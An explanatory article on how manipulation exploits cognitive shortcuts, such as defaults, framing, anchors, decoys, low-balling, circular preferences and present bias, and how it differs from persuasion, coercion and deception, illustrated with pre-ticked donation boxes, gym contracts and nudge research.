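# Manipulation through cognitive biases and bounded rationality, and how it differs from deception

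## Manipulation, deception and bounded rationality defined

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do, want or believe something without either giving them good reasons or forcing them. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and legal scholars study it but disagree about its exact boundaries. Much of it works because people decide with limited time, information and attention, and so rely on mental shortcuts. Someone who understands those shortcuts (the influencer) can use them to steer the person who is deciding (the target), often without making a threat or a false statement.

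A pre-ticked box on a donation page is an everyday case. In the autumn of 2020, the donation forms on several United States campaign websites included a small box, already ticked, stating that the donation would repeat every week. Unless the donor unticked it, the campaign charged the card again each week. The radio station WYSO (2023) reported that a donor named Ron, who had not seen the box, faced $20,000 in charges for donations he did not remember making. Both parties used pre-ticked boxes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found two on a Republican congressional committee's page and a pre-ticked monthly option, in larger and clearer type, on its Democratic counterpart's page (*Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks*, 2021).

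*Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of the pre-ticked weekly box by comparing eight campaigns that introduced it with eight that did not, using the donation records that payment processors must file by law. In the week before the change, 2.8% of donations to the eight campaigns that introduced the box started a series of weekly donations; in the week after, 10.1% did. The paper attributes $43.5 million to the box, about a tenth of what those campaigns raised between the change and the election. All eight had already been using a pre-ticked monthly box, so the figure measures the effect of switching from monthly to weekly, not the full effect of pre-ticking a box.

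It is harder to say how many of these donors knew what they were agreeing to. In a pilot laboratory experiment, about half of the people who were shown a similar pre-ticked box made a purchase without noticing. Refund records also suggest that some donors gave by mistake, because the weekly box raised refunds of weekly donations by $2.9 million and left refunds of other donations unchanged. But $2.9 million is a small part of $43.5 million, so either many donors saw the box and left it ticked, or many who gave by mistake never asked for a refund. Posner and colleagues conclude that the boxes deceived some of the donors, but whether "deceived" is the right word depends on how deception is defined.

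### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Rational persuasion influences people by offering reasons and evidence that they can assess. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a charity worker who asks a woman for money by pointing out her moral reasons to help people in need.

Coercion is influence by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, such as the robber's "your money or your life". Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline, which Kiener illustrates with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act. The proposal is an offer compared with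 what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. On the donation page, a donor can untick the box with one click and lose nothing, so the campaign does not coerce her.

Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday to catch a thief. Thomas Carson's slightly wider definition requires only that the deceiver not think the belief is true, so it also covers a man who convinces a traveller that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. Carson's definition suits the study of influence better, because people who try to influence others often do not care whether their targets' beliefs are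 true.

Lying, unlike deception, requires a statement but need not succeed. To lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. If drivers ask the way to Pinsk and a man at a fork in the road knowingly directs them to Minsk, he is lying to them. The man with the packed bag is not lying, because he states nothing. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception occurs only when someone forms a false belief. A successful lie is therefore one of several forms of deception.

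The donation page meets the traditional definition of deception if the donor came to believe something false, for instance that she was giving once, and the campaign intended her to believe it. A donor who never thought about repeat payments may have had no belief on the matter. Some philosophers hold that causing a false belief is deception but keeping someone ignorant is not; Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count both. A donor who read the box, meant to cancel after the first week and forgot had understood the form. On any of these definitions it is hard to say that the campaign deceived her, even though it profited from a lapse it could have predicted.

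Manipulation, as a working definition, is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, gives the example of a spouse who gets their way by making the other feel guilty without cause. The exact definition is disputed, with rival accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. The working definition mentions weakness because wearing cologne on a date is neither persuasion by argument nor coercion, yet few would call it manipulation. If manipulation covered everything except rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then rational persuasion would be the only legitimate way to influence anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls that a radical conclusion that few would accept.

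The label excludes persuasion and coercion by definition, but not deception. If a man makes his partner doubt her sound judgment so that she will rely on his, he exploits a weakness and also gives her a false belief. A child who nags for an ice cream exploits a weakness without creating a false belief.

Noggle notes that people also speak of manipulation when someone changes the target's situation rather than the target's mind. In a case he takes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a clinic refuses to admit a man named Smith, who then climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down and bring him back, believing that he is a suicide risk, and the admitting officer now has no workable choice but to give him a bed. Smith influenced the beliefs of the police and, through them, changed the officer's circumstances. A pre-ticked box belongs partly to each kind. The campaign alters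 the form, but the change matters only because of how donors read forms, since someone who checked every line would pay what she meant to pay.

### Why limited minds use shortcuts

It would be unreasonable to check every line of every form, and Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, built a theory on this kind of observation. The economics of his day assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and calculates which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with a decision-maker who chooses in a way that fits the information and computing power people actually have. He later named the idea bounded rationality. Simon's decision-maker sets an aspiration level, which is a threshold for what is good enough, then looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches it,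 a method Simon called satisficing. For example, a man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. His threshold rises if good offers come easily and falls if they are scarce.

Any finite decision-maker must use shortcuts of this sort, because exact calculation fails even in small, perfectly defined problems. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. By looking only for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible move, he cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. Thinking also takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. Perfect rationality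 would require the bettor to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Calculating the ideal point at which to stop calculating itself takes a lot of information, as Simon's example of a house seller shows. The best price to accept today equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and then setting the best possible price on every later day. With a fixed final day, he can find this price by working backwards from the end, but he must know how likely each offer is on each remaining day. That is far more than he needs to know to apply a threshold he already has. Simon's ordinary seller instead starts high, watches what offers come in and adjusts. A cleverer or better-informed seller could look further ahead, but would still need a rule for when to stop.

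A person who follows a sensible rule can still be steered. Suppose that one buyer will pay $16,000 for the house and another $25,000. If the lower bidder arrives first, the seller takes $16,000 and stops looking. A broker who favours that bidder can simply arrange for him to visit first. The broker tells the seller nothing false, and the seller acts as he would have if the offers had come in that order by chance.

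The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman approached the same limits by studying errors. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses a few cues and ignores the rest, and a cognitive bias is a predictable departure from a stated standard of rationality, such as the laws of probability. In their research programme, known as heuristics and biases, they compared people's answers with such standards and looked for mistakes that ran in one direction. For example, television pictures of a plane crash lead viewers to overestimate the danger of flying because the images come easily to mind. Such errors are useful to an influencer because they are predictable. Random mistakes would largely cancel out across a thousand donors, but a campaign can design a form around a mistake that most donors make in the same way.

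Simon also differs from Kahneman and Tversky over what has gone wrong when someone uses a shortcut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes Simon's work as changing the standard of rationality to suit limited agents, and Kahneman and Tversky's as studying how people fail to meet the existing standard. This matters for the working label, which ties manipulation to a "weakness", because the weakness that a manipulator exploits need not be a fault in the target. The seller who took $16,000 made a mistake by the older standard, but by Simon's he followed a reasonable rule and the broker took advantage of it.

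### Everyday manipulation and the reprogramming of minds

In debates on free will, "manipulation" means something much more drastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls it "global manipulation", which is the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states by brainwashing, brain engineering or supernatural means. Todd describes a typical case where neuroscientists secretly put a chip in the brain of a man named Jones and use it to give him desires. Philosophers have used the case against Harry Frankfurt's view that people act freely when they act on a desire they want to have. Suppose the neuroscientists give Jones a desire to rob a store and a desire to have that desire. If he then robs the store, he meets Frankfurt's condition, but he hardly seems free or responsible.

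Some philosophers argue that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do, a manipulator who knew enough could set up a person's whole life in advance. That person does not seem free, and it is then hard to see why anyone else in such a world would be. Those who think freedom can exist in such a world can either point to a relevant difference between the manipulated person and ordinary people, or accept that the manipulated person is free.

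Everyday manipulation is far more modest, leaving nearly all of the target's mind as it was and working with existing habits and desires. It often fails, and people can learn to resist it. By the fourth week, Posner and colleagues could no longer detect any effect of the box on donors who had already started one weekly chain, though it still worked on donors who had not. Few philosophers have explored whether a guilt trip takes away a little of the freedom that the chip takes away entirely.

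The science-fiction cases still help separate altering a mind from deceiving it, which ordinary cases mix together. Suppose that Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England. According to one argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, Andrew has not deceived Ben, because he gave Ben no evidence. If Andrew had instead written a book arguing that there are vampires in England, and Ben had read it and believed it, Andrew would have deceived him. Jones's case is even further from deception, because a desire to rob a store cannot be true or false.

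### Two questions

People may appear to consent to such influence. Ron pressed the button himself, and an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit iniuria*, holds that a willing person suffers no wrong. *Charitable giving*, an experimental study of how the wording of appeals affects donations, compares this maxim with what regulators do. They stop commercial websites from using default settings to obtain customers' data, though there is less agreement that they should stop charities from using similar methods to raise money. If the maxim settled the matter, neither practice would need regulating. Judging how much a target's agreement counts requires knowing which feature of human choice the influencer used and whether the target could have noticed.

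The other question is whether changing a person's values or world-model differs from deceiving them. A world-model is the set of assumptions by which someone turns evidence into beliefs. Values seem the clearer case, since a person can come to want something new without believing anything false. Changing a world-model is harder to distinguish from deception. A man who has learned to distrust every newspaper will read an accurate report as a sign of a cover-up, and will keep drawing false conclusions long after the person who taught him that distrust has stopped talking to him.

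## How mental shortcuts are exploited

A donor who leaves a pre-ticked box for weekly donations alone checks whether anything on the form looks wrong instead of working out whether she wants to give every week. Many techniques of influence rely on people substituting an easy question for a hard one in this way. Typically, the target relies on a cue, a feature of the situation that she can notice quickly. The cue usually goes together with something she cares about, so relying on it saves effort and rarely misleads her. The influencer either supplies the cue without the thing it normally indicates or chooses a setting in which relying on the cue gives bad answers. This shifts the target's choice in a direction the influencer can predict.

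Shoppers who cannot try every app use the average rating as a shortcut, which is reasonable as long as happy and unhappy users are about equally likely to post. In Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, Harry Brignull, a designer who studies manipulative interfaces, describes AppBooster, a product that developers could add to their apps. It asked users for a thumbs up or a thumbs down, then asked those who chose thumbs up to post their review in the app store and sent the others to a private email exchange with the developer. Every published review could be sincere, but the average no longer reflected what users thought. Apple and Google now forbid the technique.

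A message can also influence people through a mental shortcut when the cue it relies on is accurate. Researchers working with the British tax authority sent 100,000 taxpayers reminder letters with five different messages. The most effective letter said that nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time and that the recipient was in the very small minority who had not. It relied on people's habit of copying others, but what it said about others was true.

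### Framing

Describing the same outcome as a loss rather than a gain can change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

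Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge an outcome as a change from a neutral reference point. The word "saved" encourages people to start from 600 deaths and count lives saved as gains, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. Each further unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. The square root is a simple stand-in for such a curve. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of √200, or about 14, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of a third of √600, or about 8, so people prefer the certain option. For losses, the same curve gives 400 certain deaths a badness of √400, or 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths a badness of two-thirds of √600, or about 16, so people prefer the gamble.

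The mistake in the disease problem is giving both answers, since neither is wrong on its own. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, most people chose a pair of options that was plainly worse than another pair they could have had. A group of 150 people made two choices side by side, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the group, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined bets to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. Someone who can keep two decisions apart may therefore get people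 to accept a combination that they would reject if they saw it whole.

Sellers of protection have a similar opportunity, because people value getting rid of a risk more than reducing it. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment on a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it worked fully against one of two equally common strains. An insurance policy that covers fire but not flood can look like complete protection against fire or like partial protection of the house.

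Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in the disease problem among university staff and physicians. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which teams of psychologists repeated classic experiments in 36 samples, found it again at roughly half the original strength. Wording may also affect real medical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate".

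### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The best-known example is organ donation. Brignull reproduces figures that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. In countries where people had to sign up as donors, effective consent ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. In countries that presumed consent unless people objected, it ranged from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. These figures count consent on paper, not transplants. The economist Richard Thaler later found that hospital staff typically ask the family anyway, and that presumed consent often has no effect then because there is no record of what the dead person wanted. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people seldom change a default, but it does little to show that presuming consent increases the supply of organs.

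*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 controlled comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants in total. In yes-or-no choices, making "yes" the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. The overall effect was d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

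Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three reasons why defaults work. People may take the default as advice from whoever designed the form, they may see it as something they already have and would lose by switching, or they may avoid the effort of changing it. Defaults had more effect in studies where people could read them as advice or as the existing state of affairs, which fits the cue account well. A default is worth following when an employer has compared pension plans and enrols staff in the best one. A campaign that pre-ticks a weekly donation sets the default in its own interest, but the two defaults look alike to someone filling in a form.

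Defaults don't always work. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect and two found the opposite. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a default experiment that other researchers ran on 11 pools of participants. The effect was significant in ten of them, but its size ranged from about d = 0.2 to 0.9. The paper also describes a colonoscopy screening programme in which people who were posted a ready-made appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to book their own.

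The Chilean consumer agency SERNAC tested cookie notices on more than 70,000 people and found that changing the default from accepting tracking to refusing it raised refusals by 86 percentage points. Few people have strong views about a cookie notice or want to spend time on one, so nearly all of them keep the default its designer chose.

### Anchors and decoys

An anchor is a number that people see before they make an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a random percentage, asked whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then asked for an exact figure. The number plainly carried no information, yet people who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave 45%. The Many Labs teams repeated a later version of the experiment,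 with questions such as the height of Mount Everest, and found effects larger than the original ones.

Outside the laboratory, an opening number usually carries information. A shop that asks $400 for a coat normally has some idea of what similar coats sell for, so it is reasonable for a customer to start from that price and adjust. Deceptive Design explains that marketers exploit this by setting an artificially high initial price so they can offer a discount from it.

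A decoy is an extra option that few people want but that makes another option look better. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely showed 100 students a subscription page for *The Economist* with three choices: web access for $59, the print magazine for $125, and print and web together for $125. Sixteen chose web access, 84 chose the combination and nobody chose print alone. When he showed another 100 students the same page without the print-only option, 68 chose web access and 32 chose the combination. If these had been real orders, the page with the decoy would have brought in $11,444 and the page without it $8,012.

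Removing the decoy, the print-only option, changes what people choose even though nobody picks it. People find it hard to judge whether the printed magazine is worth another $66, and the decoy gives them an easier comparison, since print and web together are obviously better than print alone at the same price. Being clearly better than a similar option is a fair sign of a bargain when competing sellers set their prices independently. It is a weaker sign on the subscription page, where a single seller set all the options and prices.

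Evidence for the decoy effect is less consistent than for framing or anchoring. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when they described options with numbers, as the subscription page does, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tried the products themselves. Decoys may therefore be more useful on price lists than on shop shelves.

### Low-balling

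Low-balling gets people to agree before they know the full terms. The name comes from car sales, where a dealer quotes a very good price, waits until the customer has decided to buy and then finds a reason to raise it. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the technique in 1978 by telephoning students to recruit them for an experiment at seven in the morning. The callers told one group the time at the outset and the other only after they had agreed to take part. The second group could then change their minds, but about half of them turned up, compared with about a quarter of the first.

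Keeping to an agreement without reconsidering it is usually sensible, because the person has normally weighed it up already and others may have made plans that depend on it. A low-baller exploits this by getting the target to agree before revealing the less attractive terms. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that the technique worked when the same person made both requests, but not when someone new made the second one. This suggests that people comply more because they feel they owe something to the person they said yes to than because they have talked themselves into the task.

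By the time the low-balled students set their alarms, they knew when the experiment began. Any false impression from the first call was gone before they acted, yet the technique still worked. Anchors and decoys can also influence someone who has every relevant fact.

Low-balling resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because one has already spent money or effort on it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked 61 people to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, then noticed that both trips were on the same weekend. In the scenario, they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and the money was gone either way, but 54% chose Michigan. Brignull describes websites that attract users with a good offer, take them through a long series of steps and reveal the higher price or worse terms only at the end,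 after the users have made a decision and put work into it.

### How large the effects are

Famous demonstrations are a poor guide to how well a technique usually works, because they became famous by working well. Most of the systematic evidence concerns nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that shift choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger effect than most nudges, at 0.62. The researchers also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

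Two groups of critics replied that studies with disappointing results were missing from the pool. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of how unsuccessful studies go missing, with more weight on the models that fit better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. They found evidence against any average effect for nudges that give information or help people carry out their plans. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the options, which include defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they were less pessimistic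 about defaults.

Such corrections depend on assumptions about studies that nobody can see. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem by obtaining every trial, published or not, run by two large United States government teams that use behavioural science. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals had raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

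Selective publication inflates published effects most when studies are small. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical academic nudge reached 484 people and the typical government nudge 10,006. A study of 484 people can reliably detect only effects of about six percentage points or more. If the true effect is one or two points, the study will usually find nothing and may never be published, or it will overestimate the effect by chance and be published with an inflated figure. Different ways of measuring success add to the gap. *Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 trials, found smaller effects where researchers used broad outcome measures, which account for people who merely switch from one way of doing something to another.

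Newer estimates differ. According to Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review, preregistered studies average d = 0.23, about half the published figure. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that arrived at 0.27. One correction for publication bias barely changed that figure, and another reduced it to roughly zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected averages are misleading. About 91% of the effects in Mertens and colleagues' data are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an estimated average near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Using only the positive results and adjusting for selection, Replication Index estimates an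 average effect of 0.37, with a range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.60.

This spread matters more than the average for the study of manipulation. A government should expect its next letter to have an effect of about one percentage point. A company can test twenty versions of a page and keep the one that earns most, so its results come from the top of the range. Brignull observes that once a test shows a design is more profitable, the business is likely to adopt it with little further discussion. Companies also control their own defaults, which the government teams could seldom change. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, so the figure of 1.4 points does not cover the pre-ticked donation box, which had a much larger effect.

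*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured, not on whether they had been told about the nudge. If that holds generally, exploiting shortcuts works better for swaying undecided people than for turning people against something they care about.

### Sound rules in the wrong setting

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many so-called biases are not defects. In his view, which he calls ecological rationality, a rule is good or bad only in relation to an environment, and experimenters often make sensible rules look foolish by testing them in unusual conditions. One of his favourite examples is the rule that if you recognise only one of two things, you should guess that it is the larger or more important one. When he and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or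 San Antonio had more inhabitants, roughly two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so the rule led them to the right answer. It works because people hear about large cities more often than small ones, both in conversation and in the news. An advertiser can exploit the rule by repeating a brand name until everyone recognises it, even if the product lacks the quality that would normally have made it well known.

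Gigerenzer makes a similar point about framing. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation is often hinting that the patient should have it, while one who says that 10% die is often hinting at caution. A patient who responds to the difference may be picking up real advice. Defaults also have more effect when people can read them as advice, which supports this interpretation.

The argument does not justify every bias. *Emotion Beyond Bias* lists explanations of this type, for instance that judging frequency by what comes to mind works well where information is scarce, but describes them as inferences that nobody has firmly established. Most people in the paired bets also gave up $10 in every outcome, and it is hard to think of an environment where that would help. This seems to be a failure of attention, since nobody made the mistake after seeing the bets combined.

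Where Gigerenzer is right, though, the weakness being exploited is a mismatch between a rule and its setting, which the influencer either created or went looking for. The shopper's rule of trusting ratings was a good one until AppBooster diverted the complaints. A target who learns to ignore ratings, defaults and opening prices will be harder to steer, but she will also lose useful information wherever those cues are still reliable.

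## Exploiting inconsistent preferences and weak self-control

A seller can also profit from a buyer who has read every cue correctly, if her preferences conflict or change over time. She may pay for a swap and then pay to reverse it, or pay for a plan she will not carry out.

### Money pumps

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of them for one she prefers. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she willingly pays $1 each time. After three trades she holds the item she started with and is $3 poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

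Circular preferences can come from comparisons that each seem sensible. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, he prefers the more prestigious post. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays much more. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he is back to his original offer with $60 less.

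One reply is that a person who looks ahead will not fall for this. She knows that at the third offer she would pay to swap B for A, so if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with A and be 3 poorer. She would rather keep C, so she refuses the second offer. The trader gets a single payment of 1, and she gets C, which she prefers to A.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but describes another that it does not defeat. The trader first offers to go away for a fee of 1. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C for A. She knows all this in advance and reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the middle offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept it and take B, which she prefers to C. At the first offer, then, she must choose between ending up with B and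 paying 1 to keep A. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than the fee, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson doubts that resolving to refuse every offer is enough to defend circular preferences. When the last offer comes, she still prefers C to A, so refusing would mean choosing against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preferences, so that she no longer prefers C to A, she has escaped only by giving up the preferences that made her exploitable. If she refuses because she hates the thought of being pumped, she is letting money or chances she has already lost affect her choice.

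These replies matter more to the theory of rationality than to the study of manipulation. Gustafsson wants to show that circular preferences are irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes an earlier pump that foresight cannot stop, but questions whether being exploitable proves this. That pump works only if the exploiter is persistent, and in practice a person can keep her money by walking away from a persistent trader. Gustafsson also requires the target to know the whole scheme in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality, but real exploiters usually do know more than their targets.

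Some economists argue that because people rarely make trades that impoverish them in this way, the preferences behind such trades must also be rare. Preferences that change over time are much easier to find.

### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta formula:

U = u<sub>0</sub> + β(δu<sub>1</sub> + δ²u<sub>2</sub> + δ³u<sub>3</sub> + …)

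U is the value a person places today on a course of action, u<sub>0</sub> is how good or bad it makes today, u<sub>1</sub> is how good or bad it makes tomorrow, and so on. Delta (δ) is ordinary discounting, which reduces value by the same proportion for each day of delay. Beta (β) applies one additional reduction to everything after today. If β is 1, the person sticks to her plans unless she learns something new. If β is less than 1, she may abandon a plan when the day comes, because drawbacks that were in the future now count in full.

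Suppose a woman has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, and each gym visit takes 8 in effort on the day and brings 10 in better health later. When she plans ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β halves both and the visit still looks worthwhile. Before that discount, the net gain is 2 per visit, or 20 for ten visits. If the gym collects a flat fee later, β halves the fee too, so she will agree to pay up to 20. On the day of a visit, the effort counts in full but the benefit is still halved, so the visit is worth −8 + 5 = −3, and she stays at home all ten times. If she was naive, meaning she didn't foresee this, she has agreed to pay up to 20 for visits she never makes.

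A sophisticated buyer, who foresees her lapses, would pay nothing for that membership, but she would pay for one that helped her go. Suppose the gym gives her 4 each time she turns up and charges a flat fee of 50 later. With the gym's payment, a visit is worth −8 + 4 + 5 = 1 to her on the day, so she goes. Over ten visits she gains 20 from exercise and 40 from the gym, which leaves her 10 ahead after the fee, and the gym keeps 10 towards its running costs.

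DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, worked out which contracts are most profitable when customers are present-biased and partly naive about it. When the effort comes before the benefit, as at a gym, the firm charges less per use than each use costs it and makes its money from the flat fee. A sophisticated customer values the low price per use because it encourages her to go, while a naive one values it because she expects to go more often than she will. The same contract can therefore help the first customer and exploit the second. When the pleasure comes first, as with credit card spending, the firm makes the product cheap to take up and charges more than cost for using it, because naive customers underestimate how much they will use it.

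Being partly aware of the problem can make things worse. Suppose the woman with a β of 0.5 thinks it is 0.65, and signs a contract that fines her 2 for each visit she misses. She expects a visit to feel like −8 + 6.5 = −1.5, which is better than paying the fine. On the day it feels like −3, so she stays home and pays. After ten missed visits, the contract meant to help her has cost her 20. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people with imperfect knowledge of their own inconsistency often choose commitment contracts that harm them.

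### What gym members paid

DellaVigna and Malmendier tested some of these ideas in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), using the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At the two larger clubs, people could pay around $80 a month, prepay for a year at a discount, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual one ended unless the member signed up again.

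Monthly members who paid the full price came about 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so they paid $17.27 a visit when a pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. Over their whole membership, they lost an average of $614 out of the $1,423 they spent. Members who began with an annual contract lost nothing on average. They also overpaid per visit in their first year, but many of those who seldom came did not renew when their contracts ran out.

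Monthly members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, costing them $187 in fees, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. They were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time. A naive person can easily keep putting off the letter, because writing it is a small nuisance today and she expects to do it tomorrow. Businesses can prolong the delay with dark patterns, such as a cancel button that is hard to find.

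Some members may have chosen the flat fee to commit themselves to going more often, since each visit would then be free. That could explain why they paid $17 a visit, but not why they kept paying for months after they had stopped going. More direct evidence of overconfidence comes from a survey of 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. Those who used a health club expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the 4.17 visits a month in the clubs' records. The comparison is weak because the survey was small and its respondents were not the people in the records. DellaVigna and Malmendier also point out that members may have misjudged how busy or organised they would be, rather than their self-control. Pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also explain most of the findings, but not the optimistic forecasts.

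### Hidden prices and late repayments

A buyer can also misjudge what she will spend by overlooking part of the price. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), studied add-ons, extras that people can avoid buying but often fail to consider when they choose the main product. Over a home printer's life, the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer, yet only 3% of owners in one survey said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

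Gabaix and Laibson show that firms can do better to hide the price of an add-on when enough buyers don't think about the add-on at all. Fully rational buyers would assume that a hidden price was high, so firms would do better to publish it. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide, and guests spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80, and Hilton breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns the public about Hilton's. Guests who hear the warning can avoid Hilton's extras by bringing a mobile phone and eating elsewhere, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Hilton then costs them $90 in all, so they stay there, and Transparent gains no customers from its warning.

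Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Neither firm corrects the mistake because neither would gain by doing so. Careful guests also benefit from other guests' carelessness. If three-quarters of guests overlook the extras, the room price settles at $85. Careless guests then pay $105 in total for a room that costs the hotel $100, while careful guests pay $85 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras.

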